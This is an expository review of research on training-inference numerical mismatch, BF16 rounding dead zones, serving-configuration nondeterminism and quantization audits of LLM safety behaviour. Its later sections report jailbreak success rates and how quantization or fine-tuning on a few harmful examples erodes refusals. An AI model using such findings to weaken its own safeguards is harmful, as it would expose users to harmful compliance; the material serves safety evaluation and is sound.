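But changing the format alters several things at once. To isolate the mismatch, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* uses a sampler called VeXact, which gives exactly the same probabilities as the trainer. VeXact builds on kernels from the company Thinking Machines Lab that return the same result whatever the batch size.

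The training reward of a 30-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model rose to 0.574 and then fell to 0.255 with an ordinary vLLM sampler. With VeXact and otherwise identical settings, the reward reached 0.753. The final AIME 2024 score was 0.067 with vLLM and 0.534 with VeXact. A smaller model trained stably with VeXact on all three random seeds tested. This is strong evidence that the mismatch alone can cause a collapse.

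A further test measured the deployment gap directly during the first ten steps of training on another set of maths problems. When an ordinary sampler ran the updated weights, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction. With VeXact, all of them moved in the intended direction. *RLAX* (2025), a large training system that runs on Google's TPUs, matches part of the arithmetic by making the trainer's forward pass follow the sampler's pattern of operations.

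Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, show that BF16 does not always make the reward collapse. In their NVIDIA experiments, the reward collapsed only when vLLM used a certain set of compiler optimizations. Turning these off prevented the collapse and made each step less than 2% longer. They saw this on vLLM versions 0.12 to 0.17 but did not test later ones.

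FP16 has a narrow range, so large values can overflow. Nazemi and colleagues saw this often with a 397-billion-weight model, and each overflow wasted the replies for that step. A smaller model learned faster in FP16 than in BF16 even when the sampler and trainer matched bit for bit, so the mismatch between them cannot be the only reason for FP16's advantage.

### Is the learning rate to blame?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Precision* that the mismatch is an optimization problem. In their experiments on a 4-billion-weight Qwen model, the mismatch and the noise in the gradients grew together until training collapsed at around step 300. Cutting the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.0000001 kept the mismatch small without any change to the kernels or number format. They suggest that large updates move the weights into regions where rounding differences matter more.

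The average reply also tripled in length about 100 steps into training. Zhang and colleagues proved an upper limit on the gradient error that grows with the square of the reply length, so tripling the length raises the limit ninefold. They use the jump in length as a warning sign. Their schedule halves the learning rate at regular intervals until the rate reaches a tenth of its starting value. They set the interval to about 1.8 times the number of steps before the jump. The schedule stabilized models with 4 and 8 billion weights, as well as an FP16 run. That run collapsed without the schedule, which contradicts the claim that FP16 is enough on its own.

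These results show that smaller updates can prevent a collapse, but they don't show that the numerical mismatch is harmless. The VeXact runs and Nazemi and colleagues' runs without the compiler optimizations avoided a collapse with the same learning rate as the unstable runs. A collapse probably needs both a numerical difference and updates large enough to amplify it, so removing either can help.

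A lower learning rate also has a hidden cost, because of the way BF16 rounds small updates.

### The rounding dead zone

The trainer applies each update to master weights in FP32, then sends the sampler a copy rounded to BF16. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, found that six widely used open-source frameworks all make this copy by rounding each weight to the nearest BF16 value.

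The master weights of a newly loaded BF16 model are exactly BF16 values. An update changes the served copy only if it moves a weight more than halfway to the next BF16 value. For a weight w, this halfway distance is between |w|/512 and |w|/256, and Gao and Gao approximate it as |w|/256. Smaller updates fall into a dead zone, where they change the master weight but not the served weight.

For a weight of about 0.02, the spacing between BF16 values is 0.000122, and half of that is 0.000061. Reinforcement learning often uses a learning rate of 0.000001, and Adam, the usual optimizer, then changes the weight by roughly that amount at each step. After 61 steps in the same direction, the served weight has not moved. The 62nd step takes the master weight past the midpoint, and the served weight jumps by 0.000122. In FP16, the first jump would come at the eighth step.

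At the lower learning rate Zhang and colleagues tested, the same weight would need 611 steps. A lower rate can therefore reduce the mismatch between the sampler and the trainer while leaving both further behind the master weights.

Measurements match the arithmetic. On a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen model, Gao and Gao found that only 0.4% to 0.5% of the served weights changed at each step. The sampler's weights were typically 50 to 150 steps behind the master weights. Nazemi and colleagues independently found that 0.58% of a similar model's BF16 weights had changed after one step, compared with 4.65% in FP16. When they simulated BF16 with one, two or three extra fraction bits, each added bit made training faster.

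In one test, Gao and Gao gave the model 64 logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. When the sampler used FP32 weights, accuracy rose from 17% to 84% after one update. When it used BF16 weights rounded to the nearest value, accuracy was still only 19% after three updates. Such a large jump so quickly probably reflects a simple change, such as finishing within the length limit, rather than better reasoning. But the comparison does show that rounding held back an update that affected accuracy.

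Standard checks do not detect this lag. They compare the sampler's probabilities with the trainer's, but the trainer usually rounds the weights to BF16 for its own calculations too, so both programs use the same outdated weights and closely agree. In Gao and Gao's runs, the average difference in log-probability between the two programs stayed near 0.01 per token. The difference between the master weights and the served copy, which the frameworks do not check, grew to between 0.10 and 0.45.

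The master weights keep the small updates, so the word "discards" in the paper's title is too strong. The main effect is to delay changes to the served weights. Until a served weight moves, new replies do not reflect the earlier updates, so training may keep pushing the weight in the same direction.

### Sending the small updates to the sampler

Gao and Gao propose a fix called Fair Cast. The trainer uses stochastic rounding, instead of rounding to the nearest value, when it sends weights to the sampler. If a master weight is 0.000001 above a BF16 value and the spacing between BF16 values is 0.000122, the weight is rounded up with a probability of about 0.8%. Across many weights and steps, small updates therefore have the right effect on average. The trainer must also use the same rounded copy as the sampler. Without this, training collapsed in several runs.

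In 25 pairs of runs comparing Fair Cast with ordinary rounding, Fair Cast finished more than one percentage point ahead in 18, within one point in 6 and behind in 1, with an average gain of 6.1 points. The gains varied widely. On zebra puzzles, which involve working out who lives in which house, average accuracy was 57% with Fair Cast and 33% without it, but accuracy in one of the four Fair Cast runs also fell sharply near the end. On several maths and coding tests, the difference was three points or less.

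On one task involving lists of numbers, Fair Cast scored 52.3%, compared with 66.8% for ordinary rounding. With Fair Cast, the model quickly learned to give answers without working them out. Sending the sampler a moving average of recent master weights restored a controlled delay and raised accuracy to about 71%. The accidental lag from ordinary rounding can therefore sometimes help, by stopping the model from settling too early on a poor strategy.

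Nazemi and colleagues provide the strongest support for the explanation. With stochastic rounding, models with 1.5, 14 and 30 billion weights learned as fast in BF16 as in FP16. Doubling the learning rate also closed the gap in the smallest model, but it moved the model's policy about 1.5 times as far from the original model's. On AIME problems, models trained in ordinary BF16 usually caught up later, which again suggests that the dead zone mainly delays learning.

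### The saved model can differ from the tested one

Because of the dead zone, the model developers test also differs from the master weights they save. During training, they usually test the BF16 copy that the sampler uses. The master weights contain many small changes that have never affected a reply, so training could not have corrected any harm those changes cause together.

Gao and Gao found that the saved master could score 12 to 50 points below its served copy. The largest gap was on the programming test HumanEval+, where the served copy scored 59.8% and the master 9.1%. Five of nine runs with ordinary rounding had a gap of at least 12 points at some stage, and two still had one at the end. In 12 runs with Fair Cast, the gap never exceeded 3 points.

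They also converted saved master weights to different formats. The FP8 versions went through either BF16 or FP16 first.

| Format of the converted model | HumanEval+, ordinary rounding | HumanEval+, Fair Cast | Countdown (number puzzles), ordinary rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 58.5% | 64.6% | 21.9% |
| FP8 via BF16 | 60.4% | 61.0% | 20.3% |
| FP16 | 16.5% | 62.2% | 10.2% |
| FP8 via FP16 | 28.1% | 61.0% | 10.2% |

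With ordinary rounding, the more precise FP16 version was much worse than the BF16 version. FP16 is fine enough to keep many of the small untested changes that converting to BF16 removes. The FP16 model's replies on HumanEval+ averaged 1,679 tokens, compared with 344 for the BF16 model.

If a developer tests the BF16 copy and then releases an FP16 version of the same master weights, the released model could therefore behave very differently from the tested one. FP16's extra precision does not make the BF16 test more reliable. The FP8 results show that even two builds with the same final format can differ.

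These experiments used models with at most 4 billion weights, and most of the gaps at the end of training were smaller than the extreme case. The tasks were puzzles, maths and code, and neither Gao and Gao nor the other reinforcement-learning studies tested refusals. But the dead zone depends only on the sizes of the weights and updates, so it should also affect reinforcement learning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, if the learning rate is similarly low. Gao and Gao recommend releasing the BF16 copy, or an FP8 version made from it, and testing again before releasing an FP16 version or resuming training from the saved master.

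## Experiments that serve the same weights in different ways

Gao and Gao's largest gaps arose because converting one set of master weights to two formats produced two different models. A developer can avoid this by releasing exactly the weights that passed the tests. But whoever serves those weights still chooses the batch size, the GPU, the cache settings and the inference engine. Researchers have varied each of these choices while keeping the weights fixed.

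A new setup can change the text of a reply without changing its grade (right or wrong, refused or not). It can also change many grades without changing the average. For these experiments, churn is the share of prompts whose grade differs between two setups, and the net shift is the change in the average grade.

### Batch size and server load

In 2025 Thinking Machines Lab sent a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical until the 103rd token.

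Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that nearly all language-model services give inconsistent results mainly because the load on a server varies, and the batch size varies with it. This also happens on CPUs and TPUs. Threads racing to add to a shared total could in principle cause inconsistent results too, but the company does not consider this the main reason.

The company then switched to kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. This suggests that the earlier differences came from changes in batch size rather than from racing threads, which ordinary inference kernels mostly avoid. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also identifies varying batch size as the largest source of nondeterminism.

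In *Where Greedy Evaluation Noise Comes From*, Ronan (2026) ran a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model twice on the same MMLU-Pro questions, using one running vLLM server. The two runs gave identical replies to 32.0% of the questions and received the same grade on 91.7%. In another test, replies from newly started servers that each handled 96 requests at once received different grades on 4.7% to 6.1% of questions. When the server handled one request at a time, it reproduced every reply.

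The order of the prompts also affects grades, because it determines which requests share a batch. With a 4-billion-weight model and 2,244 test items, shuffling the order changed 3.7% to 4.6% of grades. vLLM compiles some of its code at startup and caches the result. Forcing it to recompile everything changed up to 4.7% of grades, so compilation, which testers rarely record, can affect grades as much as batching does.

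### GPU type and number

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 or 8 billion weights on twelve setups, one for each combination of two GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (two and four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). They used greedy decoding and repeated the experiment in three number formats. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve setups, in percentage points, on two sets of maths problems.

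| Model | AIME 2024: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | MATH500: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The 9.15 is less alarming than it looks because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. If a model had an even chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, its score would have a standard deviation of 0.5 / √30, or 9.1 points, which is close to the first model's 9.15. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the first model's score varied by only about one point.

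FP16 gave steadier accuracy than BF16 in six of the eight comparisons. The two exceptions may be chance, since a standard deviation estimated from twelve setups is imprecise. Reply length gives clearer evidence because it uses information from every question, and it was steadier in FP16 than in BF16 in all twelve comparisons that Yuan and colleagues tabulate. On AIME, the length of the first model's reply to a given question had an average standard deviation of 9,190 tokens in BF16, 5,990 in FP16 and zero in FP32. For the two models without long reasoning, the BF16 figures were 211 and 119 tokens. Part of the difference between the two kinds of model comes from the length limits, which were 32,768 tokens for the reasoning models and 2,048 for the others.

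The twelve setups vary three things at once, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the GPU, but Ronan's experiment does. Moving the 4-billion-weight model between four recent NVIDIA GPUs changed 3.8% to 5.0% of grades, about as many as shuffling the prompts. Restarting the engine with the prompts in the same order changed at most 0.013% of grades on three of the GPUs, but 2.7% on the fourth, a consumer RTX 5080. A tester who only repeated the run on one of those three GPUs would have concluded that the results were stable.

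Closely related chips can produce exactly the same results. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* reports a small example from 2026 experiments with Llama 3.1 8B. Different versions of the A100 gave identical bits, while an RTX A6000 added numbers in a different order.

*Beyond Reproducibility* examines the token probabilities behind the generated text. The study used four models with 8 to 12 billion weights on three NVIDIA GPUs and Huawei's Ascend 910. The researchers ran each of ten test questions repeatedly in batches of 2 to 16, alongside other, randomly chosen questions. They recorded how much the probability of each possible next token varied between runs, up to the point where any two replies diverged.

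The variation was similar for every model and chip. The formula for turning logits into probabilities mostly explains why middling probabilities varied far more than those near 0 or 1. If one token's logit shifts by a small amount δ, its probability p changes by about

p(1 − p) × δ.

The same shift therefore moves a probability of 50% about 25 times as far as one of 99%. If all models have similar numerical noise, those with less stable scores must be less sure of their next tokens or write longer replies. A single run that records probabilities could then show which prompts are most likely to give different results. However, the study compares runs on the same chip and does not measure how much probabilities differ between chips.

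### The prefix cache

Many requests begin with text that the server has already processed, such as a developer's standing instructions or the earlier turns of a conversation. A prefix cache stores the keys and values that the attention layers computed for that text, so the engine does not have to recompute them. In exact arithmetic, reusing them would not change the reply.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (Patodiya, 2026) tested this on 80 tasks in which a model uses software tools over several turns, making about ten requests per task. The server handled one request at a time with greedy decoding, which ruled out batch effects. Patodiya ran each of ten combinations of model, format and engine twice with the cache off, and the second runs matched the first in all 277,280 tokens and their probabilities.

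Turning the cache on changed the model's replies in many episodes. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B in llama.cpp. The second column comes from a single task order, and the third is an average over ten random orders with another of llama.cpp's caches turned off. The fourth gives the median change the cache made to the gap between the top two logits.

| Weight format | Episodes changed, one order | Episodes changed, ten orders | Change in the gap | Tokens with a gap below 0.1 |
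|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 36.2% | 37.4% | 0.028 | 0.6% |
| 8-bit | 61.3% | 59.5% | 0.10 | 0.5% |
| 4-bit | 75.0% | 82.5% | 0.16 | 0.6% |
| 3-bit | 77.5% | 77.1% | 0.14 | 0.6% |

An episode counts as changed if even one token differs, so these figures are much higher than the share of tasks whose result would change. In vLLM with 16-bit weights, the cache changed 62.5% of episodes for the same model and 53.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

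The last two columns show why quantized models changed more often. Near-ties were about equally common in every format, but the cache shifted the gap several times as much when the weights were quantized. The flips also followed the margin rule. In the 4-bit model, 19 of the 42 tokens with a gap below 0.1 flipped, while none of the 8,038 with a gap above 3 did.

The engine computes the cached values for the model's earlier replies one token at a time, as it generates those replies. With the cache off, it recomputes the values for many tokens at once, using different kernels. For quantized weights, llama.cpp's kernels also round the numbers passing between layers to 8 bits, so a tiny difference before rounding can become a much larger one after it. Patodiya did not separate the effect of this rounding from the effect of changing kernels.

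In a further test, Patodiya separated the effect of the kernels from that of the weights by expanding the 4-bit weights to 16 bits, which kept their values almost exactly, and running them on 16-bit kernels. The share of changed episodes fell from 81.9% to 33.4%, close to the 37.5% for the original 16-bit model on the same task orders. Most of the extra instability therefore came from the arithmetic that llama.cpp uses for 4-bit weights. Another engine could serve the same 4-bit build with less instability.

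Cached replies also depend on what the server did earlier. By default, llama.cpp keeps a second cache of whole conversations and picks the stored one that best matches a new request. Repeating a run of the 4-bit model changed 31 of the 80 episodes with this second cache on, and one with it off. When Patodiya restored the cache to the same state before each request, every reply repeated exactly, so the server was deterministic but its replies depended on a state that the user could not see.

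A safety test that sends single prompts to a fresh server mostly measures replies generated without a useful cache, but people who use agents mostly get replies generated with one. Patodiya did not test refusals, and the models completed too few agent tasks to show whether the cache affects success. On 500 school maths questions, the cache changed the 4-bit model's text for 45.4%, but it changed whether the answer was correct for only 12. Nine of those answers became right and three became wrong, which could easily be chance.

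### Inference engines, templates and default settings

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five inference engines with a reference, Hugging Face's Transformers library. They ran five models on one H100 with 16-bit weights, greedy decoding and one request at a time. They prepared the prompts themselves so that every engine would receive the same text.

The largest gap was on the GSM8K maths test, where DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5% on the reference and 61.9% on Ollama, an engine built on llama.cpp. Changing the GPU or batch size had much less effect. Scores on the same test moved by less than one point between an H100 and an L40, and by at most about half a point when the batch size rose from one to four.

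Pape and colleagues traced the largest gaps to two settings unrelated to floating-point arithmetic. Ollama and LMDeploy added an extra start-of-text token to some prompts, even though the researchers had told Ollama to use the prompt as given. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. This harms mathematical reasoning, which requires repeating the same numbers. The table shows GSM8K scores and the points gained by correcting each setting.

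| Model and engine | Score | Reference score | Gain without the extra token | Gain without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 74.30% | 84.23% | 8.34 | 1.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Ollama | 61.87% | 78.47% | 7.35 | 11.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, LMDeploy | 73.54% | 78.47% | 4.70 | no penalty applied |

These gains account for nearly all of the first and third gaps. For the DeepSeek model on Ollama, the gains add up to more than the gap, so the two effects probably overlap. The other three engines, which had neither problem, scored within 0.3 points of the reference on this test.

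Numerical differences remained after these corrections, but they did not consistently raise or lower scores. On GPQA, a set of 198 science questions, turning off the prefix cache raised the DeepSeek model's score by 3.54 points on Ollama and lowered it by 0.51 on llama.cpp. When two tokens tied exactly, LMDeploy picked whichever a parallel search found first. Making it pick the same token as the reference lowered the model's score by 3.54 points, or seven questions.

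Pape and colleagues also ran JailbreakBench, a safety test that measures how often disguised harmful requests get a model to comply. The success rate against the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines, while the rate against Llama 3.1 8B stayed steady. On vLLM, the attacks succeeded 51.8% of the time against the DeepSeek model and 2.0% against Llama. A model that complies about half the time probably has many more prompts on which refusing and complying are nearly tied than a model that almost always refuses, so small changes can change more of its responses.

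Pape and colleagues traced causes only on GSM8K and GPQA, so it is unknown how much of the 8.9 points comes from numerical differences. The extra token and the repetition penalty could affect refusals as well as maths. Whatever the cause, users get both the engine's default settings and its rounding, so a safety result from one engine may not hold on another. The fix does depend on the cause, because anyone can correct a setting, but removing the numerical differences requires other kernels.

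Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) separate prompt handling from arithmetic more directly in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*. They tested three models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights on five frameworks and six benchmarks. Two of the frameworks, Hugging Face's pipeline and LangChain, only wrap the reference program and use the same weights and kernels. With greedy decoding and matched settings, the pipeline's scores equalled the reference's. LangChain formats prompts differently, which changed one Llama model's scores by an average of 4.9 points even though the arithmetic was the same.

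vLLM matched the reference almost exactly for the Llama and Gemma models but moved the Qwen model's scores by an average of 2.5 points. Masoudian and colleagues attribute this to vLLM's kernels. That is doubtful, because random flips largely cancel on tests this big (one has 14,042 questions), and the same kernels barely affected the other two models. A setting specific to the Qwen model seems at least as likely.

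When each framework used its own default settings, about 39% of the variability in scores came from the choice of framework. The rest came from random sampling and from differences between the defaults. The 39% includes the effects of prompt handling, so the share due to arithmetic is smaller. Scores on factual tests varied more than scores on tests of social bias.

Numerical changes within a single engine can still alter many outputs. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) changed only the software that computes attention and found different text on 39% to 55% of prompts.

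Readers can seldom check published results for these effects. Pape and colleagues identified 9,018 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 that ran language models locally. Of the 2,257 that provided no code, only 36% named the engine used to run the model.

### Bounding a safety rate on a new engine

A developer who changes inference engines can repeat the safety tests, but that means generating new replies and paying for a person or another model to judge them. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (Kulynych and Asoodeh, 2026) describes a way to estimate, without any new judging, how much a rate measured in the original tests could have changed.

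Suppose the original engine gives a reply the probability Q and the new engine gives the same reply the probability P. Their ratio, L = P / Q, shows how much more or less often the new engine would write it. The developer draws n replies from the original engine, computes L for each, and sorts the ratios from largest to smallest. If k of the n original replies complied with a harmful request, the compliance rate on the new engine is at most about

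(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₖ) / n.

This is the worst case, in which the harmful replies are the ones whose probability rose the most. Adding up the k smallest ratios instead gives the lower limit. The method also rescales the ratios so they average 1.

For example, ten replies might have the ratios 1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If one of the ten complied, the original rate is 10%, and the new rate must lie between 7% and 13%. A simpler and more common method computes one maximum gap and applies it to every rate. Here that gap is 6 percentage points (the total amount by which ratios exceed 1, divided by ten), which gives a range of 4% to 16%. The new method helps most when the original rate is close to 0% or 100%, and a model that refuses reliably should have a compliance rate close to 0%.

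The limits apply to any score between 0 and 1, so the same ratios would also work for toxicity or accuracy on those prompts. The range is wide because it has to cover the worst case for any such score, and that case rarely happens.

Kulynych and Asoodeh tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B with three sets of harmful requests. When they moved the model from Transformers to vLLM, the limits were fairly narrow, within 5 points of the original rate on the StrongREJECT set. The limits were wide for the FP8 and 4-bit versions. On HarmBench, the 4-bit version's actual rate came close to the lower limit, so a wide range can indicate a real need to test the model again.

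The result is only an estimate because it comes from a limited sample, and a reply that is rare on the old engine but common on the new one may never appear in that sample. It also covers only the prompts in the test. The method assumes that both engines sample at random from their probabilities. Under greedy decoding, each engine has only one possible reply to a prompt, so when the two replies differ, the ratio gives no information about the new engine's reply. The developer also has to compute P with the new engine's real template and settings, or the estimate will leave out the kind of change that caused Ollama's largest gaps.

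### Why unstable text need not mean an unstable average

*Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on how changes in a model's text relate to changes in its scores. Rane fixed the analysis plan in advance, then ran a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on vLLM with greedy decoding and graded its answers to 3,380 maths, knowledge and coding questions.

| What changed between runs | Replies with different text | Grades changed |
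|---|---|---|
| Nothing (engine restarted) | 24.6% | 1.38% |
| Order of the requests | 29.0% | 1.72% |
| Prefix cache turned on | 29.6% | 1.62% |
| Attention cache stored in FP8 | 54.2% | 3.36% |
| Weights stored in FP8 | 55.4% | 3.38% |

Most differences in wording don't change the final answer, but occasionally one does. On one maths problem, all three runs without the prefix cache gave the correct answer, 26. With the cache on, the text was the same for almost half its length, then had one extra word, and the reasoning after that led to an answer of 13.

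Rane tested seven features that would leave replies unchanged in exact arithmetic, including the prefix cache. They changed 1.47% to 1.78% of grades, about as many as shuffling the requests did. With kernels whose results don't depend on the batch, none of the seven changed any tokens, so their effect came entirely from the order of additions. The two FP8 settings still changed 3.4% to 3.9% of grades, because they store numbers less precisely.

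Average accuracy moved by less than half a point in every case with ordinary kernels. Compared with one of the reference runs, the FP8 cache made 63 wrong answers right and 61 right answers wrong. These changes nearly cancel out, so a developer who checked only the average would have missed them.

As with repeated training runs, most gains and losses cancel. Suppose a share c of n grades changes, each change is equally likely to go either way, and the changes are independent. The net shift then has a standard deviation of

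√(c / n).

For Rane's shuffled requests, the formula gives √(0.0172 / 3,380), or 0.23 percentage points. In Ronan's repeated run, 8.3% of grades changed. The formula gives 0.37 points for the full 6,016 questions and 1.8 points for a sample of 250, close to the 0.4 and 1.9 or so that Ronan reports. Therefore, only large tests can have a stable average when the text changes a lot between runs.

Churn also depends on the task. In Rane's tests, the features that are exact in theory changed at most 0.41% of grades on short knowledge questions but 4.5% to 6.5% on long maths derivations, where a changed token has many more chances to affect the answer. The 10% of questions with the narrowest gaps between top tokens accounted for 70% of the flips, and reply length predicted flips almost as well. An ordinary model's first few words usually determine whether it refuses, so its refusals may be fairly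 stable. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it refuses or complies, so its refusals may be less stable.

The changes do not cancel if something pushes them in one direction, as a repetition penalty or an extra token can, and a larger test will not average that effect away. On small safety tests, the effect is hard to distinguish from random changes. JailbreakBench, for example, has 100 harmful requests. If a quarter of the outcomes differed at random between any two engines, the formula gives a typical difference of 5 points between two engines, and the highest and lowest of six would usually be about 9 points apart. The 8.9-point spread that Pape and colleagues found could therefore arise without any engine making the model less safe overall, if that many outcomes differed. Comparing the engines prompt by prompt would help to show which explanation is right, because random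 changes go both ways in similar numbers, while a harmful setting mostly turns refusals into compliance.

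## Audits of safety behaviour in quantized models

Unlike changing the batch or kernels, quantization alters the weights, so it could shift many of a model's refusals in the same direction. To test this, researchers quantize a released model with one or more tools and give every version the same harmful requests. A judge, usually another AI model, labels each reply as a refusal or as compliance. The most common test set, AdvBench, has 520 direct harmful instructions.

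A model's harmful compliance, or attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that it complies with. Its over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. An audit needs to measure both, because the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.03) across the 21 models in *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026).

### How the main quantization tools differ

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, only scales and rounds each group of weights. GPTQ rounds the weights a few at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to offset the resulting error on sample text. AWQ uses sample text to find the weights that multiply the largest activations, and scales those up before rounding so that they lose less precision. NF4 spaces its sixteen values to suit the bell-shaped distribution of typical weights. GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, offers precision levels from Q8_0 down to Q2_K. Its popular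 Q4_K_M level stores most weights at 4 bits but keeps some of the more sensitive matrices at 6 bits.

All of these methods work on a finished model. Quantization-aware training instead continues training with the rounding applied, so the weights can adapt to it. Researchers often group QLoRA with it, although QLoRA freezes the 4-bit weights and trains a small higher-precision addition to them. Both can change a model's behaviour through the extra training as well as the rounding.

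### Conflicting results

Hong and others (2024) published an early broad audit covering eight aspects of trustworthiness. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) summarizes the results as showing that quantization was generally safer than pruning (deleting weights), and that Llama 2 models stayed as fair or became fairer at 4 bits or more.

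Later audits were less reassuring. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) tested 66 quantized variants of four models. Post-training quantization and quantization-aware training could both reduce safety, but quantization-aware training did worse. No method was best across all models and benchmarks. People labelled 4,268 replies, equivalent to only four full sets of answers to the study's 1,067 questions, so most variants had no complete set of human labels.

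Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, also found that every quantization method they tried made models less safe. But Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found that 4-bit AWQ left the attack success rate unchanged or lower in seven of nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model before quantization, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) found that the refusal rate, as labelled by an AI judge, changed by up to 57 percentage points in some builds but by less than 3 in every Q4_K_M build. A second, direct measure of refusal fell by up to 68 points.

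The table adds three audits: *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026), *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026), and *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026). All rows are for 4-bit weights.

| Study | Models | Method | Measure | Change from the original model |
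|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | AWQ | Attack success | 17 points less safe |
| Prasad and Pal | Nine | AWQ | Attack success | Same or safer in seven |
| Kadadekar | Five, up to 7B | AWQ | Refusal, labelled by an AI judge | Up to 56.8 points |
| Kadadekar | Six, up to 7B | Q4_K_M | Refusal, labelled by an AI judge | At most 2.7 points |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | AWQ | Harmful compliance | 3.7 points safer |
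| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | INT4 (whole-number levels) | Harmful compliance | 4.3 points less safe |
| Abbas and colleagues | Eight, below 2B | NF4 | Harmful compliance, corrected with human labels | 2.6 points less safe on average |
| Hua and colleagues | Ten, 0.5B to 14B | Four methods | Social bias | No consistent direction |

Most 8-bit builds stayed closer to the original model than 4-bit builds did. Hua and colleagues counted four to six times as many changed behaviours at 4 bits as at 8. But an 8-bit comparison can still be misleading. Abbas and colleagues found that with LLM.int8(), a common 8-bit method, a model's answers depend on the other requests in the batch. Rearranging the batch changed 0.57 to 1.19 times as many answers as switching from 16 to 8 bits.

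The evidence on model size is also mixed. Al Hakim and colleagues report that the larger models in Kharinaev and colleagues' study behaved more consistently across methods, but Hua and colleagues found no reliable advantage for larger models.

### One bit width, many builds

Two audits of Llama 3.2 1B on AdvBench got very different results. Abbas and colleagues found that NF4 quantization lowered the model's refusal rate by 0.4 points. On Kadadekar's direct refusal measure, the AWQ build lost 61.8 points and the GPTQ build lost 68.2. By the AI judge's ratings, no model's Q4_K_M build changed by more than 2.7 points. All of these are 4-bit builds, so bit width cannot explain the difference.

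The quantization method may not fully explain the damage either, since Prasad and Pal's AWQ builds mostly stayed as safe as the originals. Kadadekar also scored how closely each build's ordinary answers matched reference texts, and this score rose by more than 8 points for both damaged Llama builds. Rounding errors alone would be unlikely to improve it that much, so something else may have changed, such as the prompt template or the inference engine. The number of builds at each level implies that two of the six models had no 16-bit baseline and that Kadadekar compared their builds with a Q8_0 file instead. AWQ and GPTQ builds normally run on different software from GGUF files such as Q8_0, and Pape and colleagues showed how much an engine's default settings can matter. Separate experiments compare quantization with random disturbances of the same size to investigate why one build shifts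 and another does not.

Kadadekar mainly asked whether a developer can skip safety tests when a quantized build still scores well on quality. In nine builds, refusal fell by 12 to 68 points while the quality score fell by less than 2. A developer who checked only quality would have approved all nine, whatever caused the drop in refusal.

### Effects of fine-tuning and sampling

Some of the damage that audits attribute to quantization has other causes. Chen and colleagues list an attack success rate of 0.3% for the original Llama 2 7B and 42.4% for its 4-bit AWQ build, but they measured the two under different sampling settings. Under the AWQ build's settings, the original model's rate was 25.1%. Quantization therefore added 17.3 points, and the change in sampling settings accounts for the rest.

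Even the 17.3 points may not all come from rounding. The 8-bit AWQ build reached 39.1% with the same settings. Its levels are about 17 times as fine as 4-bit ones, so if rounding were the cause, it should have been much closer to the original.

QLoRA shows the same pattern. After training on ten harmless conversations, the 4-bit Llama build had an attack success rate of 42.3% and the 8-bit build 41.7%. These similar rates suggest that fine-tuning caused most of the loss of safety. Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning alone can make a model more harmful. Training on ten harmful examples instead raised the 4-bit QLoRA rate to 85.3%, and raised the rate for AQLM, another method that includes fine-tuning, from 18.5% to 77.4%. Someone who downloads a stranger's build usually cannot check which examples it was trained on.

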